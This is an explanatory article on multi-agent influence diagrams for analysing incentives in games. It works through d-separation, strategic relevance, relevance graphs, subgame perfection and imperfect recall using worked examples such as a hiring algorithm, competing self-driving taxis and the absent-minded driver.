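# Incentive analysis with graphical models of games

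## How a game is drawn as a multi-agent influence diagram

In game theory, a game is a situation in which several agents make choices and what each of them gets depends on the others' choices. People usually analyse a game by writing down every agent's payoff for every possible outcome and then working out what rational agents would do. Often nobody knows the payoffs that precisely. A company that lets a program sort its job applications knows that it wants diligent workers and that applicants want jobs, but it would struggle to put a number on either. It does know who decides what, what each party can observe when deciding, and which facts matter to whom. Incentive analysis with graphical models starts from this structure and is used to study what one can say about an agent's reasons for acting without knowing the exact payoffs.

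Most of this work rests on the multi-agent influence diagram (MAID), a graph that Koller and Milch introduced in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001). They wanted to solve games more efficiently. The two standard ways to write down a game are a tree of all possible courses of play and a matrix of all possible plans, and Koller and Milch argued that both obscure much of the structure of real-world games. An algorithm that exploits this structure can solve games far too large for the older methods. Other researchers later used MAIDs to study incentives.

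### A worker, a degree and a hiring algorithm

*Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Hammond, Fox et al., 2021) explains MAIDs with a small hiring game, which goes back to the economist Michael Spence's work on job-market signalling in the 1970s. A worker is by nature either hard-working or lazy, and knows which when deciding whether to go to university before applying for a job. Three years of study reduce the worker's utility, and reduce it more if the worker is lazy. The company wants to hire hard workers, but the algorithm that does its hiring can observe only whether a worker went to university. A hard-working employee is worth the same to the company with or without a degree.

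The payoffs here are illustrative. Half of all workers are hard-working. A job adds 4 to any worker's payoff, while a degree subtracts 1 from a hard worker's payoff and 5 from a lazy worker's. The company gets 3 for hiring a hard worker, −2 for hiring a lazy one and 0 for rejecting either. There are eight possible outcomes, one for each combination of worker type, degree choice and hiring decision.

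| Temperament | Degree | Algorithm's choice | Worker's payoff | Company's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard-working | Yes | Hire | 3 | 3 |
| Hard-working | Yes | Reject | −1 | 0 |
| Hard-working | No | Hire | 4 | 3 |
| Hard-working | No | Reject | 0 | 0 |
| Lazy | Yes | Hire | −1 | −2 |
| Lazy | Yes | Reject | −5 | 0 |
| Lazy | No | Hire | 4 | −2 |
| Lazy | No | Reject | 0 | 0 |

### Nodes, arrows and information

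A MAID extends an older kind of graph, the Bayesian network. This is a directed acyclic graph: a set of nodes with arrows between them, arranged so that nobody who follows the arrows can return to the starting point. Each node stands for a random variable. The nodes from which arrows lead into a variable are its parents, and every variable has a table that gives its probabilities for each combination of its parents' values. Multiplying the entries of these tables gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

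P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | parents of v₁) × … × P(vₙ | parents of vₙ)

Twenty yes-or-no variables have more than a million joint outcomes, but if none of them has more than two parents, twenty tables of at most four rows each describe the whole distribution.

In the 1980s decision analysts, Ronald Howard and James Matheson among them, used graphs of this kind for the decision problem of a single person. They added nodes for the person's choices and for what the person wants, and called the result an influence diagram. Ross Shachter's work of 1986 already recognised that such diagrams could cover several agents, though by Koller and Milch's account the idea then lay dormant for some time. Their MAID takes it up with three types of node:

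- A chance node (a circle or oval) stands for something that no agent chooses.
- A decision node (a square or rectangle) belongs to one agent, who picks its value.
- A utility node (a diamond) also belongs to one agent. Its value is a number that its parents fix completely, and an agent with several utility nodes wants their sum to be large.

An arrow into a chance or utility node means that the node's value can depend on the parent's value. Arrows into a decision node are called information edges. They are usually dotted and show what the agent observes before it chooses. In Koller and Milch's definition, no arrow leaves a utility node.

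The hiring game needs five nodes. X is the worker's temperament, D1 the worker's decision about university and D2 the algorithm's decision about hiring; U1 and U2 are the utilities of the worker and of the company. Seven arrows connect them:

- X → D1, an information edge: workers know their own temperament.
- D1 → D2, an information edge: the algorithm observes whether the worker has a degree.
- X → U1, D1 → U1 and D2 → U1: the worker's payoff depends on temperament (through the cost of studying), on the degree and on the job.
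- X → U2 and D2 → U2: the company's payoff depends on whom it hires.

The game is interesting mainly because two arrows are absent. There is no arrow from X to D2, because the algorithm cannot observe temperament, and there is none from D1 to U2, because the company has no direct stake in anyone's education. A rational algorithm can therefore treat graduates differently from other applicants only because a degree is evidence about temperament. This holds for any payoffs that fit the graph, so the structure alone tells us something about the algorithm's reasons. The modeller assumes much less by including an arrow than by leaving one out. The arrow from X to U1 allows temperament to affect the worker's payoff, but it would still be correct if temperament had no effect.

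The modeller has some choice in how much detail to draw. One could split U1 into a node for the job, whose only parent is D2, and a node for the burden of study, whose parents are X and D1. The worker's total payoff would be the same, but specifying it would take six numbers instead of eight, and the graph would show that the value of a job does not depend on temperament. Terminology also varies slightly. Koller and Milch include the numbers in the MAID, whereas Hammond and colleagues (2021) use "diagram" for the graph alone and call the graph with its numbers a multi-agent influence model.

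### Policies and equilibria

The decision nodes have no probability tables because the agents supply them. A decision rule gives the probability of each action at one decision, for each thing the agent may observe there. The worker's rule consists of two probabilities, that of studying if hard-working and that of studying if lazy. The algorithm's rule also has two, the probability of hiring a graduate and that of hiring someone without a degree. An agent's policy (often called a "strategy" in game theory) consists of all its decision rules, and a policy profile consists of one policy for every agent. In the hiring game, each agent has only one decision, so its policy is a single decision rule.

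Once every decision has a rule, nothing distinguishes a decision node from a chance node any longer, and the whole diagram has become a Bayesian network. For the hiring game the probability of a course of play is

P(x, d1, d2) = P(x) × π₁(d1 | x) × π₂(d2 | d1)

where π₁ is the worker's decision rule and π₂ the algorithm's. An agent's expected utility is the expected sum of its utility nodes under this distribution. A policy profile is a Nash equilibrium if no agent can raise its expected utility by changing only its own policy.

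Suppose hard workers study, lazy workers do not, and the algorithm hires only graduates. A hard worker gets 4 − 1 = 3 and would get 0 without the degree. A lazy worker gets 0 and would be hired with a degree, but would then get 4 − 5 = −1. Every graduate is hard-working and worth 3 to the company, while every non-graduate is lazy, so the company does better to reject them. Neither the worker nor the company can gain by changing policy alone, so the profile is an equilibrium, with an expected utility of 1.5 for each.

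Now suppose nobody studies and the algorithm hires everybody. Every worker gets 4, and a degree would only reduce that by its cost. An applicant without a degree is now as likely to be hard-working as lazy, so hiring one brings the company ½ × 3 + ½ × (−2) = 0.5 on average, against 0 for a rejection. This too is an equilibrium, with an expected utility of 4 for the worker and 0.5 for the company. Since no graduate ever applies, the company would do equally well if the algorithm's rule were to reject graduates.

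So the same graph and numbers have one equilibrium in which hard workers have a good reason to study and another in which they have none. The company does better in the first, and the worker does better in the second. Explaining why an agent acts may therefore require an assumption about what the other agents are doing, as well as the graph and the payoffs. In a third equilibrium, the agents randomise. One hard worker in three studies, no lazy worker does, and the algorithm hires every graduate and three quarters of the other applicants. A hard worker then has an expected payoff of 3 with or without a degree. Two in five of the applicants without degrees are hard-working, which is the share at which the company breaks even on hiring them.

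Equilibria of this sort do not always exist. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if each agent can choose at random, once at the start, among complete plans for the game. A policy in a MAID instead randomises separately at each decision, and *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) shows that some games have no equilibrium under this restriction. An equilibrium does exist if every agent has perfect recall, meaning that at each decision it remembers everything it did and observed at its earlier ones. A somewhat weaker condition on the graph also guarantees one. The hiring game has perfect recall because each side decides only once.

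### Reading independence off the graph

To draw conclusions that hold for all payoffs, one must determine from the graph which variables can carry information about which others. The standard test is d-separation, which comes from the study of Bayesian networks. It examines the paths between two variables, which may follow arrows in either direction, and how the arrows meet at each node on a path.

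In a chain A → B → C, learning the value at one end can provide information about the other end, unless the value of B is already known. The hiring game contains the chain X → D1 → D2. In the equilibrium with degrees, anyone who learns that the algorithm hired an applicant can infer that the applicant is hard-working. Someone who already knows whether the applicant has a degree learns nothing more about this from the hiring decision, because the algorithm had no other information about the applicant.

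A fork, A ← B → C, has a common source in the middle. Temperament affects both the degree and the company's payoff, along the path D1 ← X → U2, so a degree can be informative about how much a worker will earn for the company. Again, learning the value of the middle node closes the path.

Colliders, A → B ← C, work the opposite way, because the path starts closed and learning B opens it. For example, a car may fail to start because of an empty tank or a flat battery, which are independent faults. But someone who knows that the car will not start, and then finds the tank full, has reason to suspect the battery. Learning a later consequence of B, such as that the driver missed a meeting, also opens the path.

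A set of variables Y blocks a path if the path contains a chain or a fork whose middle node is in Y, or a collider whose middle node is neither in Y nor an ancestor of anything in Y. A node's ancestors are the nodes from which you can reach it by following the arrows. Y d-separates two variables if it blocks every path between them; otherwise, they are d-connected given Y.

The two utilities in the hiring game are d-connected when nothing is known, for instance through the fork at X. Hammond and colleagues (2021) note that X and D2 together d-separate them. The only arrows at U2 come in from X and D2, so every path from U2 first goes backward along one of these arrows. Because the arrow points out of X or D2, that node cannot be a collider on the path, and knowing its value blocks the path. Someone who knows the worker's temperament and the hiring decision can therefore learn nothing more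 about the company's payoff from the worker's.

The reliability of d-separation, and of every graph test for incentives, depends on two properties, soundness and completeness. A test is sound if a negative answer is always right. d-separation is sound, so if Y d-separates two variables, they are independent given Y under every set of probabilities that fits the graph. A test is complete if a positive answer is right for at least one choice of numbers on that graph. d-separation is also complete, so if two variables are d-connected given Y, some set of probabilities that fits the graph makes them dependent given Y.

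The second guarantee still allows a positive answer to be wrong about a particular game, as the hiring game shows. Given D1 and the company's payoff U2, the collider X → U2 ← D2 is open, so the test is positive, meaning that temperament (X) and hiring (D2) may carry information about each other. With the payoffs in the table they carry none, because U2 already reveals D2. The payoff is 3 or −2 if the algorithm hired the worker and 0 if it did not. If a lazy recruit earned the company 0 instead of −2, the graph would be the same, but a payoff of 0 could mean either a rejection or a lazy recruit. If the algorithm sometimes hires and sometimes rejects applicants who look the same to it, then when the payoff is 0, learning that it hired this one would show that the worker is lazy.

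Koller and Milch's test for strategic relevance, which is whether the best rule at one decision can depend on the rule at another, is sound and complete in the same sense. They concede that when the test reports relevance, a particular game with that graph may still have none. They add that no test using only the graph could be more precise, since theirs reports relevance only where some choice of numbers would produce it. A negative answer can therefore rule out an incentive even if the payoffs are wrong, while a positive answer is a reason to check the numbers.

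### The graph compared with the game tree

The game tree, or extensive form, is the usual way to draw a game that unfolds in steps. Each branching point is a move by an agent or by chance, each path from the root to a leaf is one complete play of the game, and the payoffs are written at the leaves. The tree of the hiring game branches first on temperament, then on the degree, then on hiring, so it has seven branching points and eight leaves, one leaf for each row of the table above.

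The game tree shows every course of play, which the MAID does not, but other features are harder to find in it. The algorithm's decision appears at four separate points in the tree. To show that the algorithm cannot observe temperament, the tree must join these points in pairs called "information sets", within which the agent cannot tell where it is. The MAID shows the same thing with a single decision node, D2, and no arrow to it from temperament, X. To see from the tree that the company does not care about degrees, a reader must compare the payoffs at the leaves pair by pair. Hammond and colleagues (2023) consider a variant in which the company wants workers who have studied and does not care about their temperament. Only the payoffs at the leaves of the tree change, while in the MAID an arrow from D1 to U2 replaces the one from X to U2.

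A MAID can also be far smaller than the game tree. Koller and Milch imagine a road being built from north to south, with plots of land on both sides and a different owner for each plot. Each owner decides what to build when the road arrives, knowing some private information about the land and seeing what stands immediately to the north on either side of the road. The owner's payoff depends on that private information, the owner's own building, and the buildings to the north, to the south and across the road. A MAID for n owners has n chance nodes and n decision nodes, no decision has more than three parents, and the diagram grows in proportion to n. The tree has to branch on all 2n variables. If each variable has three possible values, the tree has 3⁸ = 6,561 leaves for four owners and 3⁶⁸, about 3 × 10³², for 34. In the MAID, each owner's payoff depends on at most five variables, so it needs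 at most 3⁵ = 243 entries, or about 8,000 for all 34 owners.

The saving arises because each owner interacts with only a few of the others. When every payoff depends on every player's decisions, a MAID's payoff tables are as large as the tree.

Converting between a MAID and a game tree loses nothing of game-theoretic substance. To turn a MAID into a tree, one orders the variables to follow the arrows and branches on each in turn. To compute equilibria, it is enough to branch on the decisions and on any variable that some agent observes. In both of their papers, Hammond and colleagues prove that the Nash equilibria of the tree and of the MAID correspond. Turning a tree into a MAID takes some judgement, because the tree does not show that the worker's two branching points, one for each temperament, are the same real-world choice about university. Someone who doesn't know this can still give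 every information set its own node, but the diagram will be larger than necessary.

Trees keep one clear advantage, in asymmetric games, where the moves available later depend on what happened before. Suppose two agents take turns up to ten times, and each can end the game on its turn. The tree has eleven leaves, one for each turn at which the game can stop and one for the case in which nobody stops it. A MAID needs a value for all ten decisions, even those the agents never reach, so a utility node that depends on when the game ended has a table of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rows, nearly all of them redundant. Koller and Milch acknowledged from the start that a naive MAID of an asymmetric game can be exponentially larger than the tree. One remedy is to store each table as a small tree, which is why Hammond and colleagues can say that a MAID never needs more space than the game tree. This saves storage,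 but the early exits appear only in the tables, and the graph still shows ten decisions in a row with no sign that most of them may never take place.

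## When the best choice at one decision depends on another decision

Koller and Milch explain strategic relevance with a story about two neighbours. Alice is considering building a patio, which she would value more with an ocean view, but a tree in Bob's yard blocks the view. She could poison the tree. Bob would not know she had done it, but he can see whether the tree is getting sick and can pay a tree doctor to make it less likely to die over the winter. Alice has to decide whether to build the patio before she learns whether the tree survives. When she decides, she knows whether a tree doctor has come but cannot see how healthy the tree is.

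In the game Tree Killer, Alice makes the decisions PoisonTree and BuildPatio, and Bob makes the decision TreeDoctor. Whether Alice should poison the tree depends on what Bob does about a sick tree, since a doctor might save it. Bob does not need to know what Alice does, because he can see whether the tree is sick, and a sick tree's chance of dying is the same whatever made it sick. So PoisonTree relies on TreeDoctor, but not vice versa.

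In general, decision A relies on decision B, and B is strategically relevant to A, if changing the rule at B can change which rule is best at A. The full definition compares two policy profiles that differ only in the rule at B. A relies on B if there are two such profiles and a rule for A such that

- the rule is optimal under the first profile, and
- it is not optimal under the second, and neither is any other rule that agrees with it on every observation that could occur under the first.

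The last clause is there because of observations that have probability zero. A game from Hammond and colleagues shows why the clause matters. Two self-driving taxis from rival companies stop, one after the other, at one of two neighbouring hotels, one expensive and one cheap. Guests of the expensive hotel tip better, but two taxis at the same hotel compete for guests. The second taxi can see where the first has stopped.

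| First taxi | Second taxi | First taxi's payoff | Second taxi's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expensive | Expensive | 2 | 2 |
| Expensive | Cheap | 5 | 3 |
| Cheap | Expensive | 3 | 5 |
| Cheap | Cheap | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the first taxi always stops at the expensive hotel. "Always go to the cheap hotel" is then an optimal rule for the second taxi. It earns the second taxi 3, and what it prescribes when the first taxi is at the cheap hotel doesn't matter, because that never happens. If the first taxi switches to the cheap hotel, the same rule earns the second taxi 1, when it could have earned 5 at the expensive hotel. Without the clause, the second taxi would therefore count as relying on the first, even though it can see where the first taxi is and needs to know nothing else. With the clause, it does not, because the rule "take the other hotel" agrees with the old rule on the only observation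 that used to occur and is optimal both before and after the switch.

Koller and Milch's 2001 definition lacks the clause. Hammond and colleagues include it, as does *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* (Fox, MacDermott and colleagues, 2023), but both state it with the probabilities of the second profile instead of the first. This must be a mistake, because the clause would then have no effect. Two rules that agree on everything that can occur under a profile have the same expected utility under it, so either both are optimal there or neither is.

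### A test that needs only the graph

Nobody could check this definition by comparing every pair of profiles for every possible set of payoffs. Koller and Milch therefore derive a test on the graph. Hold all rules fixed except the one at A. The choice at A can affect only utility nodes that are downstream of A, meaning that one can reach them from A by following the arrows. For each observation o that can occur, the best action a is the one that maximises

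Σ E[U | a, o]

where the sum runs over the deciding agent's own utility nodes U downstream of A. The rule at B can matter to A only if changing it can change one of these conditional expectations.

A decision rule is a table of probabilities, and Geiger, Verma and Pearl showed in 1990 how to tell when changing one table in a Bayesian network can affect a conditional probability elsewhere. We can add an imaginary parent R to B and let the value of R determine which table B uses. Changing the rule at B then means changing the value of R, and d-separation shows whether R can carry any information about U. Koller and Milch call B s-reachable from A if, given A and everything the agent observes at A, R is d-connected to at least one of the agent's own utility nodes downstream of A.

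The test is sound and complete, so a negative result holds for all payoffs and probabilities, and a positive result holds for at least some. A single pass finds every decision that is s-reachable from A, in time proportional to the number of nodes.

In Tree Killer, the path from Alice's first rule to Bob's payoff is R → PoisonTree → TreeSick → TreeDead → Bob's utility. Bob's observation of TreeSick blocks this path. The path from Bob's rule to Alice's payoff is R → TreeDoctor → TreeDead → Alice's utility. This path is open because Alice has observed nothing on it when she decides whether to poison the tree.

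Koller and Milch apply the test to five small games between two agents, a and b, who each make one decision. In the first game, b sees a's choice, as in the taxi game, so a relies on b but b does not rely on a. In the second, b cannot see a's choice but sees a chance event that a's choice influences, and that choice affects b's payoff only through the event. Here too, b does not rely on a, for the same reason that Bob does not rely on Alice.

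The third and fourth games have simultaneous moves. If both payoffs depend on both choices, each agent relies on the other. But if a's payoff does not depend on what b does, a can choose its best move without knowing b's rule, and only b relies on a. So simultaneous moves alone do not make two agents rely on each other.

Hammond and colleagues extend the test to chance and utility nodes under the name r-reachability. The imaginary parent now goes on a node that no agent controls, and the test shows whether that node's probabilities or payoffs can affect the best rule at a decision. In the hiring game, the share of hard workers in the population is relevant to the algorithm, which has to guess each applicant's temperament. It is not relevant to the worker, who knows their own temperament and, for a given hiring rule, has no reason to care how common it is. The cost of a degree is relevant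 to the worker but not to the algorithm, so making university cheaper can change the best hiring rule only by changing who studies. (Mechanised graphs, which researchers use to predict the effect of changing a game, show all these dependencies as arrows.)

### Seeing a bet without knowing what it means

An agent who sees another's choice can still need to know the rule behind it, as in Koller and Milch's fifth game. Agent a looks at a card and decides whether to bet. Agent b sees whether a has bet, but not the card, and then decides whether to bet. Both agents' payoffs depend on the card and the two bets.

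Koller and Milch give no payoffs, so suppose that the card is high or low with equal probability and that no money changes hands unless a bets. If a bets and b does not, b pays 1 to a. If both bet, b pays 2 to a when the card is high and receives 2 from a when it is low.

If agent a bets only on high cards, b can infer from a bet that the card is high. Agent b would then lose 2 by betting and only 1 by staying out, so b should stay out. If agent a bets on every card, b learns nothing about the card from the bet. Agent b then breaks even on average by betting and still loses 1 by staying out, so b should bet. Agent b sees the same bet in both cases, but the best response depends on how agent a decides when to bet. If agent a always bets on high cards and sometimes bluffs on low ones, b should bet when agent a bluffs on more than a third of the low cards.

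On the graph, the path from a's rule to b's payoff is R → a's bet ← card → b's utility. The bet is a collider, and because b observes it, the path is open. As with the car that would not start, the bet has two possible explanations, a good card and a loose betting rule, and how much it reveals about one depends on the other. b would no longer need to know a's rule if a had to bet without seeing the card, which would remove the arrow from the card to the bet, or if b could see the card too.

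Alice is in b's position when she decides whether to build the patio. She knows whether a tree doctor has come, but what she can infer about the tree from a visit depends on when Bob calls one. If he calls one only when the tree is sick, a visit is evidence of sickness, which favors building the patio, but if he calls one every autumn, a visit is no evidence either way. BuildPatio therefore relies on TreeDoctor even though Alice observes Bob's choice.

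The hiring game has the same pattern, with temperament in place of the card and the degree in place of the bet. When hard workers study and lazy ones do not, the algorithm's only optimal rule is to hire graduates and reject everyone else. If the workers change their rule so that nobody studies, an applicant without a degree is worth 0.5 to the company on average instead of −2, and the algorithm should hire every applicant. Some applicants had no degree before the change too, so the clause about probability zero does not apply, and the algorithm's decision relies on the worker's.

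The worker's decision also relies on the algorithm's, because a degree raises a hard worker's payoff from 0 to 3 if the algorithm hires only graduates but lowers it from 4 to 3 if the algorithm hires everybody.

With different payoffs, the algorithm's best choice may not depend on the worker's. If a lazy worker earned the company 1 instead of costing it 2, the algorithm should hire every applicant no matter who studies. The graph would be the same, so D1 would still be s-reachable from D2, but in this game the algorithm's decision would not rely on the worker's.

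### Solving a game in pieces

The relevance graph collects these results. Its nodes are the game's decisions, and an arrow runs from each decision to every decision it relies on, so each arrow points to the decision that must be settled first. Koller and Milch (2001) and Hammond and colleagues draw the arrows this way. Koller and Milch reverse them in their 2003 journal article, and mechanised graphs also use the reverse direction.

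Tree Killer has three arrows: from PoisonTree to TreeDoctor, from PoisonTree to BuildPatio, and from BuildPatio to TreeDoctor. These arrows fix the order in which to solve the game. Suppose the tree gets sick with probability 0.8 if it is poisoned and 0.1 if it is not. A sick tree dies with probability 0.9 if untreated and 0.3 if a doctor treats it, and a healthy tree survives. Bob loses 10 if the tree dies and 2 if he hires a doctor. Alice gains 5 from a patio with a view and loses 1 from a patio without one.

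TreeDoctor does not rely on any other decision, so it can be solved first. If the tree is sick, Bob expects to lose 9 without a doctor and 3 + 2 = 5 with one, so he calls one only for a sick tree. BuildPatio can then be solved using Bob's rule. If a doctor comes, the tree is sick and will die with probability 0.3, so building the patio gains Alice 0.3 × 5 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.8 on average. If no doctor comes, the tree is healthy and she should not build.

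The remaining decision is PoisonTree. Poisoning the tree raises the probability of a doctor's visit from 0.1 to 0.8, which is worth 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 to Alice, so she should do it if the direct loss of utility from poisoning is less than 0.56. If Bob never called a doctor, Alice would build only if she had poisoned the tree, and poisoning it would be worth 0.72 × 5 − 0.28 × 1 = 3.32.

Game theorists have long solved games backwards like this when every player can see every earlier move. In Tree Killer, neither player sees everything, but the method still works because the relevance graph has no cycles.

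In the hiring game, each decision relies on the other, so the relevance graph is a cycle and neither decision can be solved first. Koller and Milch handle such cases by grouping decisions into strongly connected components. A component is a set of decisions, as large as possible, in which following the arrows can lead from any decision to any other. Replacing each component with a single node always produces a graph without cycles.

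Their algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy profile that gives every action positive probability. It picks a component that relies on no other, finds an equilibrium among the decisions in that component while all other rules stay fixed, and keeps the rules it has found. It then repeats this with a component that relies only on those already solved, until it has solved them all. Within each component, it builds a small game tree and passes it to a standard solver. The rules in components it has not yet reached are still arbitrary, but this does not affect the solution because the current component does not rely on them.

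Koller and Milch show that if two decisions are each irrelevant to A, they are also irrelevant to it together. One can move between policy profiles that differ at several irrelevant decisions by changing one decision at a time, and A's rule remains optimal after each step.

They tried the algorithm on the road-building game. Each owner sees what stands immediately to the north but has to anticipate the decisions of the owners across the road and to the south, and relies only on those two decisions. The owner to the north acts on private information, like the card player, but this information affects only that owner's payoff, so the others don't need to infer it. The components are therefore pairs of plots facing each other, and the algorithm solves one pair at a time, starting from the southern end.

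Standard solvers work with a matrix that has an entry for every combination of complete plans. If each variable has three values, an owner who observes three variables can face 27 situations and so has 3²⁷ plans, or about 7.6 trillion. The two northernmost owners observe only their private information, so each has 3³ = 27 plans. With four owners, the matrix has (3²⁷)² × (3³)² = 3⁶⁰ entries, about 4.2 × 10²⁸. (Koller and Milch print 4.7 × 10²⁷, which is 3⁵⁸ and does not match their formula.) Their algorithm solved the game for 34 owners, whose tree has 3⁶⁸ leaves, in about 1 hour and 21 minutes. Its running time grew polynomially with the number of owners.

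The road suits this method very well because no component has more than two decisions. If every decision relied on every other, there would be a single component and the method would not help. Koller and Milch left open whether one could also exploit structure within a component. Small components do not make every game easy. Fox and colleagues show that even checking whether a given policy profile is an equilibrium is intractable in the worst case, partly because computing probabilities in a large, densely connected Bayesian network is itself hard.

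### Subgames and empty threats

The taxi game has three equilibria in which neither taxi randomises:

- The first taxi goes to the expensive hotel, and the second always takes the other hotel. The payoffs are 5 and 3.
- The first taxi goes to the expensive hotel, and the second always goes to the cheap one. The payoffs are again 5 and 3.
- The first taxi goes to the cheap hotel, and the second always goes to the expensive one. The payoffs are 3 and 5.

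In the last of these, the second taxi does well because its rule includes a threat to stop at the expensive hotel even if the first taxi is already there. A first taxi that believes this expects 2 at the expensive hotel and 3 at the cheap one, so it goes to the cheap one. The threat is empty, because if the first taxi did stop at the expensive hotel, the second would get 2 for joining it and 3 for going elsewhere. The profile is still an equilibrium because the second taxi never has to carry out the threat, so including it in the rule doesn't lower the second taxi's payoff.

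In the 1960s the economist Reinhard Selten proposed a stricter condition that excludes such threats. A subgame is a part of a game that one can solve independently of the rest. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if the agents' rules also form an equilibrium in every subgame, including those the agents never reach. In the game trees Selten had in mind, a subgame is a branching point and everything that follows it, as long as no information set is partly inside the subgame and partly outside it.

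Hammond and colleagues define subgames for MAIDs using r-reachability. A set of nodes qualifies if it contains everything r-reachable from its own decisions and every node on a directed path between two of its members. Each such set gives one subgame for each combination of values that the nodes outside it can take. In the taxi game, the second taxi's decision and utility form such a set, which gives two subgames, one for each hotel where the first taxi may have stopped. The second taxi's best response is the cheap hotel in one subgame and the expensive hotel in the other. Only the first of the three equilibria includes both responses, so only it is subgame perfect.

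For this game the tree gives the same answer. Hammond and colleagues show that in other games, a MAID can have subgames that cannot be found in the tree. In an example from Fox and colleagues, a taxi must complete a quota of journeys. The taxi knows whether it has met its quota and decides whether to offer Alice, a passenger, a discount. It pays a penalty if she refuses the ride while it is still below the quota. Alice sees the price but not the quota, and only the price affects what a ride is worth to her.

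Suppose that a ride is worth 10 to Alice and costs 8, or 6 with the discount, and that her rule is to refuse any ride at full price. The taxi's best response is always to offer the discount, so Alice never has to refuse and gains 4 instead of 2. Her threat is empty, since she would be better off accepting a ride at 8 than going without. Subgame perfection does not exclude this threat in the tree. Alice does not know whether the taxi has met its quota, so her information sets span both main branches, and the tree has no subgame smaller than the whole game. In the MAID, her best choice does not depend on anything to do with the quota, so her decision and her utility form their own subgame, and subgame perfection excludes the threat. Hammond and colleagues (2023) therefore argue that MAIDs can rule out more empty threats than trees.

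Neither approach helps within a component where the decisions all rely on one another. The hiring game has no subgame apart from itself, so subgame perfection excludes none of its Nash equilibria. Another of Selten's conditions, trembling-hand perfection, can sometimes help. It requires each agent's policy to be the limit of policies that are best responses when everyone makes mistakes with some small probability, as that probability goes to zero.

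Hammond and colleagues apply trembling-hand perfection to two security agencies that each decide whether to launch a cyberattack on the other. If both attack, each loses 2. If only one attacks, its victim loses 4 and the attacker loses nothing. If neither attacks, neither loses anything. Both attacking is an equilibrium, and so is neither attacking. But if the other agency plans to hold back but has a small probability ε of attacking by mistake, an agency expects to lose 4ε by holding back and 2ε by attacking. Trembling-hand perfection therefore rules out the peaceful equilibrium and leaves the one that is worse for both agencies.

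Even this condition allows many possibilities in the hiring game. For example, it allows an equilibrium in which nobody studies and the algorithm hires all non-graduates but would reject any graduate. Rejecting graduates is a best response, even though it may look unreasonable, if the few people who go to university by mistake are mostly lazy. The condition allows this because it does not specify who is more likely to make that mistake.

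### Agents that forget

Koller and Milch prove that their algorithm always finds an equilibrium if every agent has perfect recall. They need this assumption because, without it, the rule at each decision can be optimal given the others while the policy as a whole is poor. Suppose an agent twice chooses between a left and a right button. It gets 2 for pressing right both times, 1 for pressing left both times and 0 otherwise. If it cannot remember its first press, it cannot improve on "left, left" by changing either decision alone, although "right, right" would earn twice as much.

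An agent that remembers avoids this problem. When it makes the second decision, it knows the first one and everything the first could have depended on, so every path from the earlier rule to its later payoffs is blocked. The agent's later decisions therefore never rely on its earlier ones. One can choose the rule for the second press first, which is to repeat the first press, and then see that the first press should be on the right.

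Fox and colleagues use a version of matching pennies to show how forgetting can leave a game without an equilibrium when agents randomise separately at each decision. Alice and Bob each choose heads or tails. Alice wins 1 from Bob if their choices match, and Bob wins 1 from Alice if they differ. Bob has to submit his choice in advance and confirm it on the day of the game, when he no longer remembers what he submitted. He loses if he confirms a different choice.

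Suppose there were an equilibrium. If Alice always chose the same side, Bob would always choose the other, and she would want to switch. So Alice must randomise, which makes sense only if heads and tails are equally good for her. For that, the probability that Bob both submits and confirms heads must equal the probability that he both submits and confirms tails. So if he submits heads with probability p, he must confirm heads with probability 1 − p. His two moves then disagree with probability p² + (1 − p)², which is at least one half. He loses 1 when they disagree and breaks even on average when they agree, so his expected loss is at least 0.5. But he could at least break even on average by always playing the side that Alice chooses less often. He would therefore change his policy, so there is no equilibrium.

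Bob needs to be unpredictable but also consistent. He could do both by tossing a coin before the game to choose between two plans, playing heads twice or tails twice. This is called a mixed policy, and Nash's theorem guarantees an equilibrium in policies of this kind. However, a mixed policy can take exponentially more numbers to write down than a policy that randomises at each decision.

Bob is forgetful, meaning he doesn't remember what he chose. An agent may also be absent-minded, meaning it doesn't know whether it has already chosen. The standard example, by the economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein, is a driver on a motorway with two exits that look the same. The driver gets 0 for taking the first exit, 4 for taking the second and 1 for driving past both. Because the driver can't tell which exit they have reached, they have to use the same decision rule at both.

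Always exiting earns 0 and never exiting earns 1, so no mixture of these two plans can earn more than 1. If the driver randomises anew at each exit and leaves with probability 1/3, the expected payoff is (2/3 × 1/3) × 4 + (2/3)² × 1 = 4/3. Randomising at each decision is better for the driver, although it caused the problem in Bob's case. Fox and colleagues show that absent-mindedness, too, can leave a game without an equilibrium if agents randomise separately each time they choose.

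An agent has "sufficient recall" if the relevance graph has no cycle among that agent's own decisions. If every agent has sufficient recall, the game has an equilibrium in which agents randomise separately at each decision, even if they don't remember everything. If the relevance graph has no cycles at all, the game has what Fox and colleagues call "sufficient information", and they prove that it has an equilibrium without any randomising. Both conditions are quick to check on the graph. The game about the taxi's quota has sufficient information, although Alice cannot see everything that the taxi sees. The hiring game has sufficient recall but not sufficient information. The version of matching pennies in which Bob forgets has neither, because his two decisions rely on each other.

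Fox and colleagues also point to situations where imperfect recall is hard to avoid. A team whose members share a goal but cannot communicate fully resembles a single agent with a bad memory. It is forgetful if members do not know what their teammates did or saw, and absent-minded if they do not know whether their teammates have acted. Imperfect recall also arises in Markov games, which model agents that act repeatedly as the state of the world changes. These agents often have to learn one policy that depends only on the current state and applies at every time step, which makes them absent-minded like the driver. A Markov game that never ends may have no equilibrium in such policies.

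## Four reasons an agent can have to care about its decision

A relevance graph shows which other rules an agent has to know to choose well, but not whether the agent has any reason to prefer one action to another. In *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, Pfeffer and Gal (2007) asked what has to hold in a MAID for an agent to care about its decision.

An agent cares about a decision if, with everyone else's rules fixed, there is some observation o at which two actions a and a′ give it different expected utilities:

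E[U | a, o] ≠ E[U | a′, o]

Here U is the sum of the agent's own utility nodes. A decision is effective if this can happen there.

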